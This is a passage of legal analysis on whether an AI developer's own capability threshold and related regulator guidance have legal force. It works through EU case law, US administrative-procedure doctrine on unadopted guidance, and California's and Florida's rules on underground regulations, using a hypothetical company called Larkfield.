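If the Belgian hospital sued Larkfield for negligence, its lawyers might cite *Grimaldi* and ask the court to consider the High level. The argument would fail because the Commission did not write or recommend that level. The hospital could still offer the framework as evidence, but *Grimaldi* would not require the judge to weigh it. The argument is stronger for the code, which supplements Article 55 and which the Commission has endorsed, although the code is not formally a recommendation either.

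*Fédération bancaire française* (2021) concerned guidelines from the European Banking Authority, a Union agency, on how banks design and sell products to consumers. France's banking regulator announced that it would follow them, and a trade association for French banks challenged the announcement. The Court of Justice held that the guidelines were not binding, so nobody could bring a direct action to annul them. But a national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The Court then found that the agency had stayed within the powers the legislature had given it, and upheld the guidelines.

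This form of review applies to acts of Union institutions and bodies, so neither the hospital nor a rival could use it against Larkfield's threshold. But if the AI Office published guidelines telling every developer to adopt Larkfield's High level, a court could ask whether the AI Office had the power to do that. The question might rarely reach a national court, because only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, but a developer that the Commission had fined could raise it when challenging the fine. If the AI Office only pressed for a common tier in taskforce meetings, a court might have no text to review.

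### Harmonised standards

The Court of Justice has gone further with harmonised standards, holding in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that one such standard was part of Union law and that the Court could therefore interpret it. The case began when stone beneath the floors of a Dublin youth centre swelled and damaged the building. The builder sued the supplier for breach of contract, and the Irish courts had to consider a harmonised standard for such stone. A private organisation, the European Committee for Standardization, had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and published a reference to it in the Union's Official Journal, and products that met it were presumed to comply with Union legislation.

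Larkfield's threshold has none of these features. The Commission did not request a particular High level, the Official Journal contains no reference to it, and meeting it creates no presumption of compliance. A supporter of the analogy could answer that Article 55 refers to the code, the code calls for the framework, and the AI Office monitors whether Larkfield follows it. That connection is real, but if it made the framework part of Union law, Larkfield could amend Union law by editing its own document, and the amendment would apply to no other company.

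The code has a better claim because the AI Office organised its drafting, the Commission and the Board assessed it, and the Act gives it some legal effect. But that effect is weaker than a presumption, and the Court has not yet ruled on a code of this kind. Even if a customer won the point, *James Elliott* would limit what they gained. The Court also held in that case that the presumption did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract. A customer suing Larkfield over a faulty model would likewise have to rely mainly on the contract.

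In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused on the grounds that the standards were under copyright and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the organisation that sold them. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

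A journalist could ask the Commission for Larkfield's unredacted framework, because the Union's rules on access cover documents that its institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. But the main reason for disclosure in *Public.Resource.Org* wouldn't apply, because Larkfield's threshold doesn't tell other companies or the public what the law requires of them. The Act also protects the confidential information that developers submit. The journalist would have to show that another public interest, perhaps the safety of people exposed to the model, outweighed Larkfield's commercial interests and the risk of helping attackers. The Commission could therefore rely on a threshold in an investigation while the public had only a summary of it.

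### Commitments that the Commission makes binding

The Commission can give one company's threshold legal force. Before asking a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make them binding by a formal decision and close the matter.

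Larkfield might offer never to release a High model in Europe without classifiers. If the Commission adopted a decision making that offer binding, Larkfield could no longer escape the promise by changing its framework. The threshold would then be backed by a Commission decision, which the Union's courts could review. The decision would bind only Larkfield, so a rival with an equally capable model could still choose a higher threshold. The Commission might also be unable to fine Larkfield for breaking the promise, because the Act provides fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested" under Article 93, and Larkfield would have offered this one. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to consult the public before it accepts such an offer.

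## When a federal agency's unadopted standard is invalid

A federal court can strike down an agency's standard if the agency skipped the required procedure, even when the standard is sensible. This usually happens when an agency calls a standard "guidance" but treats it as legally binding. Most of the leading cases come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulation.

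### Which agency statements need public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 551) defines a rule as all or part of "an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. A statement about one company can therefore be a rule. *Rulemaking*, a review of court decisions, notes that the definition covers virtually anything an agency announces about what regulated parties must or should do in the future.

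Section 553 requires notice and comment for rules, but its exceptions cover the vast majority of these statements. They exempt rules about an agency's own procedures, as well as guidance that explains existing law (interpretive rules) or announces how an agency plans to use its discretion (general statements of policy).

The good-cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment even for binding rules. The agency must find that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publish its reasons with the rule, according to the text in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023). An agency with power over AI releases might have good cause if it discovered that a model already on sale could disable hospital equipment. It would have a much weaker case if it had spent a year preparing a threshold and then claimed it had no time for comments. Section 553 also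 exempts military and foreign affairs functions.

The case against an unadopted standard runs as follows:

1. A federal agency has issued a statement that counts as a rule.
2. The statement works as a legislative rule, and no exception covers it.
3. The agency did not put the statement through notice and comment.
4. Therefore the agency adopted it unlawfully.

Agencies seldom dispute that they skipped notice and comment, since anyone can check the Federal Register. They usually argue that the statement is not a legislative rule. Courts decide this by looking at the agency's language, whether its officials remain free to depart from the statement, how they apply it, and its legal effect.

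### Whether officials remain free to decide otherwise

In the early 1970s American pipeline companies had too little natural gas for all their customers and had to decide whether to honour existing contracts or send the gas where it would do the most good. In January 1973 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated the pipelines, issued Order No. 467 without notice or comment. The order ranked customers by how they used the gas, and the Commission intended to follow this ranking unless a pipeline company showed that another plan would serve the public better. Electricity generators, which ranked low, were among the customers that challenged the order.

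In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), Judge MacKinnon held that the Commission's order was only a statement of policy. A legislative rule settles the policy, so later proceedings concern only whether the facts fit the rule and whether to waive it. An agency that issues a policy statement must still defend the policy in each case as if it had never issued the statement. The Commission had promised to let customers challenge the order's ranking itself whenever a pipeline company proposed to use it. MacKinnon added that courts should defer less to a policy adopted without public comment, because a lawsuit may be the first chance affected people have to criticise it.

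The order was still very influential. According to OpenJurist's *Pacific Lighting Service Company v. Federal Power Commission*, a pipeline company called Transwestern later proposed delivery terms that copied the order almost word for word, and the court still treated the order as policy. The Commission could impose its own plan on a pipeline only after hearings in which it found the existing plan unreasonable. OpenJurist's *Hercules Incorporated v. Federal Power Commission* describes how the Commission instead urged companies to follow its guidelines, which the court called a "jawboning strategy". Widespread compliance therefore does not by itself turn a policy statement into a legislative rule.

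The D.C. Circuit's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) concerned aflatoxins, poisons that common moulds produce on corn. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion and could take enforcement action against producers who sold corn above it. Organisations and citizens sued because the FDA had not asked for public comments on the level. The Supreme Court had already held that the food statute allowed the FDA to use action levels instead of formal regulations, but had not decided whether the Administrative Procedure Act required the agency to seek comments on them.

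The FDA argued that the limit of 20 parts per billion was not binding. To stop a shipment, the agency would still have to prove in court that the corn was "adulterated", the term in the statute, and a reading above the limit would not be enough. The court accepted this but found that the FDA had bound itself. The agency had conceded that trying to prosecute a producer whose corn was below the limit would be "daunting". A producer with corn at 19 parts per billion was therefore safe in practice, which limited the agency's discretion.

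The FDA's language also counted against it. Its regulation described an action level as the point at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated", and a notice in the Federal Register stated that corn above the level "may not be shipped in interstate commerce". The FDA also had a procedure for granting exemptions, which producers would hardly have needed if the level had only been advice.

The two cases differ because the Commission invited arguments against its ranking, while the FDA treated its number as settled. Suppose an agency that licensed AI models announced that it would examine more closely any model scoring above 60% on a test of hacking ability. If developers could argue that the test was poor, the announcement would resemble the Commission's gas ranking. If the agency instead promised to license every model scoring below 60%, it would limit its own discretion much as the FDA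 did.

### Pressure without a legal penalty

An agency can also put pressure on companies without threatening to fine them. In a directive that took effect in November 1997, OSHA (1997), the federal workplace safety agency, set up a "Cooperative Compliance Program" for employers with high injury and illness rates. According to FindLaw's text of *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*, decided in 1999, OSHA planned to give about 12,500 workplaces a comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. An employer that joined the programme was removed from the inspection list, which reduced its chance of an inspection by 70 to 90%.

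In return, the employer had to adopt a safety programme that went further than the law required. The programme had to address all hazards and generally follow applicable "voluntary standards", industry practices and suppliers' safety recommendations. *DOL defends partnership program in court* reports that more than 10,000 employers, 87% of those invited, accepted.

OSHA argued that the programme was voluntary because an employer could refuse to join without paying a fine. The court answered that an inspection could cost an employer as much as a fine, partly because comprehensive inspections often lasted several weeks. OSHA wrote in the directive that it wanted to "leverage" its limited resources, and the court took this to mean that OSHA was deliberately using its power to inspect. Judge Ginsburg called the voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". The directive could not be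 a statement of policy either, because every employer that stayed out would face an inspection and OSHA admitted that its inspectors had no choice.

The court might have accepted a narrower programme that only let employers check their own compliance with existing law instead of waiting for an inspector, because OSHA could then have argued credibly that the directive was procedural. The decision also mattered to other agencies, since Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999) reported that the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), among others, had tried to replace inspections with cooperative programmes.

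A year later the same court struck down a memorandum on air pollution. Factories and power stations needed operating permits from their states, and a state could not issue a permit if the EPA objected. A 1992 EPA regulation required "periodic monitoring" of pollution where a plant's existing standard required none. Two EPA office directors, Schaeffer and Seitz, told the states in *Periodic Monitoring Guidance for Title V Operating Permits Programs* (1998) to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and to add more where it was not. A plant that already had to test its smokestack every year might now have to test it every month. The companies put the cost of a single test at tens of thousands of dollars.

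In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA's memorandum ended with a paragraph saying it was intended "solely as guidance". Judge Randolph dismissed this as boilerplate that the EPA had put in all its guidance since 1991, and compared the rest of the document to a "ukase", a Russian emperor's decree. In his view, guidance is binding in practice if an agency's field staff treat it as controlling, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if the agency leads companies or state officials to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply. State officials were already using the memorandum to demand continuous monitors from companies negotiating permits.

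Randolph also compared the memorandum with the 1992 regulation. The regulation let states add regular testing to standards that had none, but in the memorandum the EPA told them to strengthen standards that already had some. The EPA had therefore amended its regulation in substance, which it could not do without notice and comment.

### When legal effect decides the case

The mining industry lost a similar challenge in the D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). Surface coal mining makes nearby streams saltier, which raises their electrical conductivity, so scientists use conductivity to measure the damage. In 2011 the EPA issued guidance recommending that conductivity in Appalachian streams not exceed 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimetre. States issued the relevant permits, but the EPA could object to them.

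West Virginia, Kentucky and several mining companies argued that nobody seeking a permit could safely ignore the EPA's number. Judge Reggie Walton, who first heard the case, agreed. JD Supra reports that he had earlier found the EPA was applying an interim version "in a binding manner". The D.C. Circuit reversed his decision in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court.

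Kavanaugh gave the most weight to the guidance's actual legal effect and found none. State officials and permit applicants could ignore the number without legal penalty. The EPA could not enforce it against a company or cite it in court to defend the denial of a permit. The document contained no relevant commands, the EPA had put disclaimers throughout it, and there was little evidence that the agency had treated the number as binding. Companies might feel pressure to comply because they could guess what the EPA wanted, but the court did not think this was enough.

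Judge Kenneth Starr had proposed a simpler test in his partial dissent in the corn case, based on what an agency has to prove when someone defies its statement. Under his test, the statement is a legislative rule if the agency only has to show that a company violated it, but not if the agency must also justify it with evidence. Starr would have upheld the action level because the FDA had to bring scientific evidence that the corn was adulterated. He admitted that action levels came "tantalizingly close" to being substantive rules, since producers needed exceptions from them.

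Starr's test is easier to apply than a list of factors, but it gives little protection to companies that comply because they can't afford a dispute. Starr recognised that agencies might use it to avoid public comment, but he considered the danger "more theoretical than real", partly because Congress can order an agency to issue regulations. That seems too optimistic, because an agency can press thousands of companies to change their conduct long before Congress responds. OSHA, for example, recruited more than 10,000 employers within months.

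Courts have not fully reconciled these decisions, and Kavanaugh described the inquiry as "quite difficult and confused". The two EPA decisions are fairly consistent, because the air-pollution memorandum told states what they had to do and most of them obeyed, while the mining guidance made recommendations that the EPA conceded states could ignore. The OSHA decision is harder to reconcile with the mining decision. In both cases, a company could refuse without breaking the law, but the court treated practical pressure as decisive only in the OSHA case. Perhaps the best explanation is that an employer who refused OSHA's offer was certain to be inspected, whereas a mining company that exceeded the recommended number might still get its permit.

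The mining case offers the safest model for an agency that wants to set a capability threshold by guidance. The agency could recommend a level, allow developers to argue against it, and justify every later decision without relying on the recommendation. The risk would be much greater if its staff then refused every application from a developer that exceeded the level.

### Who can sue, and when

Under section 704 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can generally review an agency's action only if it is final. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The EPA conceded that it had finished its mining guidance. But the guidance had no legal consequences, so the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge without deciding whether the EPA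 had authority to recommend the number in it.

A mining company could still sue after being refused a permit, but that helps only companies willing to apply on terms the EPA dislikes and wait for a refusal. A company that redesigns its mine to meet the recommendation is never refused, so it has nothing to challenge.

An agency cannot make its guidance unreviewable just by keeping the right to change it. The EPA seemed to suggest in the air-pollution case that its memorandum was not final because the agency might revise it. Randolph replied that all laws are subject to change, including the Constitution.

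The challenger also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court can remedy. The employers in the OSHA case had standing because an inspection would burden them, even though they faced no fine. The Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that losing the chance to comment is not enough unless the challenger has a concrete interest that the missing procedure could affect. A developer that could not sell its model because of an agency's threshold would easily establish standing. A researcher who thought the threshold too lenient would find it much harder, because the harm would depend on what developers and attackers later did.

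A successful procedural challenge also doesn't let an outsider direct how an agency enforces the law. The group in the corn case objected that the FDA sometimes let producers mix contaminated corn with clean corn. The FDA conceded that the mixture was adulterated, but the group still lost on this point because the agency has discretion over whether to prosecute.

### What a court sets aside and what the agency can do next

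Under section 706, courts set aside agency action taken without the required procedure. The agency can no longer use the standard, but the underlying statute remains in force. After the 1987 decision, the FDA could still prosecute a producer for selling adulterated corn if it had evidence of adulteration. A court can also leave a standard in place while the agency corrects its procedure, particularly if the mistake is minor and removing the standard would cause serious disruption.

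Courts sometimes set aside more than the challenger objected to. The companies in *Appalachian Power* challenged only parts of the EPA's memorandum, but the court set aside all of it because the parts were intertwined. The EPA's archived copy of the memorandum now opens with a warning not to rely on it.

An agency that loses this way can propose the same standard again and ask for comments. The D.C. Circuit expressly left OSHA free to do this, though Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court* reported that the programme was dead for the time being.

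An agency can also turn its standard into a real policy statement. The FDA later rewrote its regulation so that food above an action level "may be regarded as" adulterated, but kept the level for corn at 20 parts per billion. The new wording gives a producer whose corn tests at 21 parts per billion a better argument that the FDA must consider the particular case, though critics could fairly say it makes little difference to a farmer.

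In January 2004 the EPA announced a four-step strategy for improving pollution monitoring, mostly through new regulations instead of reviews of individual permits. It said this would be fairer and more efficient, and cited recent court decisions among its reasons. But in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005) the D.C. Circuit struck down the regulatory interpretation that came with this strategy. The EPA had proposed to confirm that permit officials could strengthen weak monitoring, then adopted the opposite view. Nobody could have expected that from the proposal, so the public never had a chance to comment on the position the EPA finally took.

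Two later Supreme Court decisions affect these older cases. *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) held that an agency can change its interpretation of its own regulation without notice and comment. This overturned one of the precedents cited in *Appalachian Power*, although an agency still can't add new duties to a regulation and call them an interpretation. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A legislative rule still has the force of law, but notice and comment no longer earns an agency that deference.

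In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case, but left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to set aside an agency's action for everyone. If courts lost that power, a successful challenge to a federal threshold might help only the developer that brought it. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use the good-cause exception, where it applied, to repeal regulations they considered clearly unlawful. A president can't widen the exception by memorandum, so an agency that follows this instruction must still persuade a court that it had good cause.

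### Why a company's threshold is not a rule

Suppose Larkfield has followed its High threshold in cybersecurity without exception for three years. The framework uses "will not" instead of "may", and Larkfield's staff have no power to depart from it. Customers arrange their own security around the threshold. The threshold looks at least as binding as the FDA's limit for corn, judged by its language, the freedom it leaves to staff and how they apply it.

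Larkfield's capability threshold is not a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the definition covers only an "agency statement" and Larkfield is not an authority of the United States government. The argument that the threshold is invalid therefore fails, and a court has no reason to consider how faithfully Larkfield follows it. The same is true of OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2. State versions of the doctrine, such as those in California and Florida, also apply only to government agencies.

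Ordinary dealings with the government are unlikely to turn a developer into an agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private researchers who had received millions of dollars in federal grants for a diabetes study were not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, because federal officials did not supervise them extensively from day to day. That Act uses a similar but somewhat broader definition of an agency. A developer that briefs officials before a release, or sells them a model, is much more independent than the Court's test requires. A company that the government created and controlled would be a harder case.

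Someone might object that this puts form over effect. The D.C. Circuit called its own inquiry "functional, not formal" and refused to accept OSHA's word that the programme was voluntary. A developer's threshold can determine whether millions of people may use a model, so it may affect more people than many federal regulations. If courts disregard what an agency calls its standard, they could arguably also disregard the fact that a company wrote the threshold.

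But courts use the functional test, which looks past labels, to stop agencies from avoiding the procedures Congress attached to their power over other people. Starr, who otherwise disagreed with the majority in the corn case, explained that notice and comment protects people from "coercive state power" behind policies that nobody has properly debated. The FDA could go to court to stop a farmer from selling his own corn. Larkfield can refuse to sell its own model, but it can't stop a rival from releasing an equally capable one.

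This answer is less satisfying if only a few companies can build such models and all of them adopt similar thresholds. A hospital that needs an unrestricted model to test its own defences may then have no other supplier. Even so, treating these companies as agencies would be a poor solution. A court would need a principle that covered Larkfield but not an app store's rules for software or a bank's policy on risky customers, and the Act contains none. The objection is a much better argument for a new statute requiring developers to consult the public.

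A private standard's effect matters once an agency uses the standard to pressure others. The industry standards in OSHA's programme were lawful while companies followed them by choice. They became part of an invalid rule only when OSHA promised to inspect employers that did not join. The court struck down OSHA's directive, but its decision did not affect the standards themselves.

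## Underground regulations in California and unadopted rules in Florida

Federal agencies can issue guidance without asking for public comment, because the federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules and policy statements. California's and Florida's administrative procedure acts have no general exemption for guidance, so an agency in either state can break the law by issuing a document that a federal court would accept from a federal agency.

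California calls an agency rule issued without the required rulemaking process an underground regulation, and Florida calls it an unadopted rule. In both states, whether a document counts as one depends mainly on whether it applies generally and interprets or fills in the law, and much less on whether officials feel free to depart from it.

### California's ban

Under section 11340.5 of California's Government Code, a state agency may not "issue, utilize, enforce, or attempt to enforce" any guideline, bulletin, manual or other rule that counts as a regulation unless the agency has formally adopted it and filed it with the Secretary of State. An agency can violate this section just by issuing such a rule, before using it against anyone.

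Section 11342.600 defines a regulation as every rule or "standard of general application" that a state agency adopts to carry out, "interpret, or make specific" the law it is in charge of, or to set its own procedure (Public.Law's *Government Code section 11342.600*). The word "interpret" marks the main difference from federal law, because a California agency that explains what a statute means for a whole class of cases usually must follow the full rulemaking procedure.

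The EPA's recommended limit for Appalachian streams survived a federal challenge but would probably have failed in California. It would fit California's definition of a regulation because it would apply to a whole class of permits and make a vaguer legal standard specific, and disclaimers would do little to change that. A California appeals court has treated an informational bulletin as a regulation even though it only defined some terms and created a rebuttable presumption.

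### *Tidewater* and its two-part test

Tidewater Marine Western and Zapata Gulf Pacific carried workers and supplies to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. Their crews lived in California, were on duty 12 hours a day, and earned a flat daily rate without overtime. State regulations called wage orders required overtime pay after eight hours but did not specify whether they covered crews working off the coast.

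The Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, which enforces the wage orders, at first decided such claims one by one, considering factors such as how far a vessel travelled and whether the crew paid taxes or sent their children to school in California. Later it wrote a general policy that the wage orders would apply to crews whose vessels sailed only between Californian ports or returned to the same port, if the workers lived in California and had entered into their contracts there. In 1989 the agency put the policy in a manual, partly to make its offices' decisions consistent, but did not consult employers, workers or the public.

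The California Supreme Court's *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw* (1996) sets out two conditions that make a standard a regulation:

1. The agency intends the standard to apply generally, rather than in a specific case. The standard need not cover everyone, as long as it declares how the agency will decide a certain class of cases.
2. The standard implements, interprets or makes specific the law that the agency enforces or administers, or it governs the agency's procedure.

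The manual's policy met both conditions, so it was void. The court rejected the agency's argument that its interpretation was the only reasonable one and therefore added nothing to the law. If that were true, the court reasoned, the agency would not have needed a manual to make its offices agree.

Michael Asimow, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the agency, made a more serious objection. He argued that full rulemaking is slow and expensive because an agency must prove that a regulation is necessary and respond to every comment point by point. In his view, agencies avoid it by giving staff oral instructions, deciding each case separately, or ignoring the Act. The court agreed that the public benefits when agencies can easily clarify the law, but it left any exemption to the legislature. It also thought the people an agency regulates are often best placed to warn it about unintended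 consequences.

Both points apply to AI. Developers know better than most officials which tests give misleading results. But an office that needs many months to explain what SB 53 requires of a threshold may decide not to explain it at all, leaving developers to guess.

### The exceptions

An agency may interpret the law while deciding a particular case, and the agency or a court may find that interpretation persuasive in later cases. It may also send advice letters to private parties. According to *Tidewater*, an agency can publish a manual without public comment if the manual only restates or summarises the agency's earlier decisions and letters, without commentary. Such a manual has no more authority than the decisions and letters in it.

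The legislature has added express exemptions, most of them in section 11340.9 of the Government Code. One covers rules that relate only to an agency's internal management. Another covers rules that are directed at a specifically named person or group and do not apply generally throughout the state. An agency may also keep its criteria for investigations and lawsuits out of the rulemaking process if disclosing them would, for example, help violators avoid detection.

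Section 11340.9 also exempts a rule that embodies the only legally tenable interpretation of a law. The California Supreme Court read this exemption narrowly in *Morning Star v. State Board of Equalization* (2006). A state department had assumed that every corporation with at least 50 employees handled hazardous materials and therefore owed a fee. The court held that this was a possible reading of the statute but not the only one, so the department should have adopted it as a regulation.

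### What happens after a policy is void

In *Tidewater* the Division asked the court to defer to its interpretation even if the policy was void, citing more than 80 years of experience. The court refused because deference would have penalised employers entitled to notice and a hearing who had received neither.

The court agreed with the companies about procedure, but the wage orders were still valid. If an improperly adopted policy made the underlying law unenforceable, an agency could in effect repeal a law by restating it in a manual. The court therefore interpreted the wage orders itself, giving the manual no weight, and ruled against the companies because the orders did apply to the crews.

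The same thing happened in *Alvarado v. Dart Container* (2018), a dispute over how to calculate overtime for workers who receive flat bonuses. The court again held the Division's policy void. But it found the reasoning persuasive and adopted the Division's method, which was more favourable to the worker than the employer's federal method, as CalChamber Alert's *High Court Decisions Leave Employers with Uncertainty* (2018) reports.

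A successful challenge therefore removes the agency's advantage in court but leaves the statute in force. Such a challenge helps a company most when the statute, read without the policy, does not forbid what the company did.

### The Office of Administrative Law

California's Office of Administrative Law (OAL) reviews other state agencies' regulations. An agency that wants to adopt a regulation must publish the text with its reasons, take comments, answer them in writing and send OAL the file. OAL then checks the regulation against several standards, three of which a capability threshold could have trouble meeting.

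An agency needs authority for a regulation, meaning a provision of law that permits or obliges the agency to adopt it. The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) presumes that an agency has authority if it cites a state statute or constitutional provision that permits the regulation expressly or by implication (*OAL Review for 6 APA Standards*, 2023). The agency must also show by substantial evidence, such as facts, studies or expert opinion, that the regulation is necessary. Finally, the regulation must be clear enough for the people directly affected to understand it easily (Public.Law's *Government Code section 11349*). An agency proposing a threshold for hacking ability would need evidence that models become dangerous around that level and a description precise enough for developers to apply, both of which developers themselves struggle to produce.

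Anyone can petition OAL alleging that an agency has issued or used an underground regulation. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, the agency has 45 days after the petition's publication to respond, the petitioner has 15 days to reply, and OAL must issue its determination within 120 days. The agency can usually end the process earlier by certifying that it will not use the rule. OAL may also decline a petition, for instance because it lacks staff, and Capitol Weekly notes that such a refusal is not a judgment on the petition's merits.

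OAL's determination does not bind the courts, and any interested person can ask a court to change it within 30 days of publication. A company already defending itself in court or before an agency gains little from a petition, because section 11340.5 bars the judge or agency from considering a determination on the rule at issue if the company requested it after the proceeding began. Developers would therefore do better to petition as soon as they discover a doubtful standard. They should not rely on OAL alone, though, because the programme has depended on the state's resources and priorities. OAL has issued determinations since 1986, but none from 2003 to 2005, when the programme was inactive (California Office of Administrative Law's *Underground Regulation Determinations*).

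### Florida's duty to adopt rules

Section 120.52 of Florida's *Administrative Procedure Act* (Florida Senate, 2025) defines a rule as any generally applicable statement in which an agency carries out or explains the law, sets policy, or establishes its own procedures. It defines an unadopted rule as a statement that meets this definition but has not gone through the state's adoption procedure.

A form also counts as a rule if it requests information that no statute or existing rule specifically requires. A standard questionnaire that requests test scores from AI developers could therefore be an unadopted rule. Internal memoranda are excluded only if they have no application outside the agency and affect neither private interests nor any plan or procedure important to the public.

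Florida not only bans informal rules but also requires agencies to adopt formal ones. Under section 120.54 in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), "rulemaking is not a matter of agency discretion," and an agency must adopt each statement that meets the definition of a rule as soon as feasible and practicable. The law presumes that rulemaking is feasible unless the agency proves that it has not had time to gain the necessary knowledge and experience, or that related matters remain too unsettled. The agency can also argue that rulemaking is impracticable because precise standards would be unreasonable in the circumstances or because the question is so narrow that the agency can resolve it only case by case.

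An agency with power over AI releases could plausibly make several of these arguments, since tests for dangerous capabilities change with each generation of models. The arguments would become less convincing once the agency started refusing releases based on a particular score, such as anything above 60%, because it would then probably know enough to publish that cutoff and ask for comments.

A company can challenge an unadopted rule in three ways:

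- **By petitioning the agency (section 120.54).** Within 30 days the agency must start rulemaking or announce a public hearing on the petition. If it still declines to adopt the rule after the hearing, it must publish its reasons and file them with a committee of the legislature.
- **By petitioning an administrative law judge (section 120.56).** The company must show that the statement substantially affects it and amounts to an unadopted rule. The agency then has to prove that rulemaking was not feasible or practicable. If the company wins, the agency must immediately stop relying on the statement or anything substantially similar.
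- **As a defence in its own case (section 120.57).** A company can argue, for example, that the agency refused its licence on the basis of an unadopted rule.

The statute allows 10 days to assign a judge, 30 more to hold the hearing and another 30 to decide, so a case before the judge takes at most 70 days unless someone obtains a delay. But the agency can pause the case by publishing a notice of rulemaking, and the pause lasts as long as the agency proceeds quickly and in good faith.

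Section 120.57 bars agencies and administrative law judges from basing a decision about a party's substantial interests on an unadopted rule. Both may still apply the statute and properly adopted rules to the facts, much as the court did in *Tidewater*. The section makes an exception when the legislature has recently ordered an agency to write rules and the agency has started but has not had time to finish. Even then, the agency must show, among other things, that the unadopted rule is within its powers, is not vague or arbitrary, and does not take the company by surprise. If the judge finds that an agency relied on an unadopted rule, the agency can reject that finding only for serious legal error. If it does so without good grounds, it can lose in court and have to pay the company's legal fees.

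The Florida legislature amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but left these four sections unchanged, according to the Joint Administrative Procedures Committee's *2026 Summary of Amendments to Chapter 120* (2026).

### A bulletin for every model at High

In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 and the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports. The state's rulemaking procedures apply to both, because they cover every office and officer in the executive branch (California Office of Administrative Law's *Rulemaking Process*). Suppose the attorney general's office publishes a bulletin announcing that SB 53 requires every model at a "High" cyber level to have classifiers that block requests for working attacks.

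The bulletin is almost certainly an underground regulation. It applies to a whole class of models, and it gives specific content to a statute that only requires developers to describe their safeguards and follow their frameworks. The office could reply that it doesn't decide cases under SB 53, since only a court can impose the penalty, and that the bulletin only previews its arguments. That distinguishes the office somewhat from the labour agency in *Tidewater*. But section 11340.5 also forbids attempts to enforce an unadopted standard, and developers would read the bulletin as a warning about who would be sued.

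The office's chances would improve if the bulletin only recommended classifiers as good practice and did not mention SB 53. The office could then argue that the bulletin does not interpret any law. A court might not accept this argument, because the recommendation would come from the only official who can sue under the act. An express statutory exemption would also protect the bulletin, but SB 53 appears to contain none.

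Notice and comment would probably not make the bulletin valid, because the legislature left the choice of safeguards to developers and gave the attorney general no clear power to set a minimum. OAL could therefore reject it for lack of authority. It could also find the text unclear. OpenAI and Larkfield, the company in the earlier example, define a High level for cybersecurity, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so Anthropic could not easily tell which of its models the bulletin covered.

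If a court held the bulletin void, the attorney general could still sue Larkfield for releasing a High model without classifiers, because Larkfield had promised them in its framework. The attorney general could not use the bulletin against a rival that had made no such promise. In *Tidewater*, the court held the agency's manual void, but the agency still won because the wage orders themselves required overtime pay. SB 53, by contrast, does not require anyone to use classifiers.

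### A letter quoting Larkfield's own framework

Suppose the attorney general's office writes to Larkfield after the April release. The office quotes the company's promise about classifiers, cites the finding by Larkfield's safety committee that the model had reached High, and warns that it will seek a penalty.

This letter is very probably lawful. It concerns one company and one release, so it does not meet the first part of the *Tidewater* test for a regulation. The standard it quotes comes from Larkfield, and SB 53 requires Larkfield to comply with its framework. The exemption for rules directed at a named person also suggests that the letter is lawful. Larkfield could still dispute, on the merits, what its promise meant or whether SB 53 covers it.

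The letter could create a legal problem if it applied a hidden general policy. *Tidewater* discusses an earlier dispute in which the Division used a formula from its written policy to calculate one employer's overtime. For a salaried employee earning $500 in a 50-hour week, the employer divided by the hours worked and got a base rate of $10 an hour. The Division always divided by 40, which gave $12.50. The Supreme Court considered the formula a regulation even though the dispute concerned only one employer, because the Division meant to use it in every similar case.

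Suppose the letter defines "block" as stopping at least 99% of requests for working attacks, and the office applies the same figure to every developer. Larkfield could ask a court to give the figure no weight and interpret the promise independently. Because there are so few large developers, it may be hard to tell when a series of decisions has become a policy. Identical letters to five companies would look much more like a bulletin than a single letter to Larkfield, which might reflect the facts of its case.

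### A checklist based on one company's thresholds

Finally, suppose staff at the attorney general's office use an internal checklist to score every developer's framework against OpenAI's thresholds, deducting points wherever a framework's thresholds are more permissive. The checklist meets the first part of the test because it applies to all frameworks. Whether it meets the second part depends on how the staff use the scores.

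If they use the scores only to decide which frameworks to read first, the checklist is probably internal management. *Tidewater* lists a similar-looking example, in which a court had held that a Department of Justice checklist for police breath tests of drivers was not a regulation. But that checklist covered how to run a test, whereas this one would be used to assess the content of a company's framework against another company's limits.

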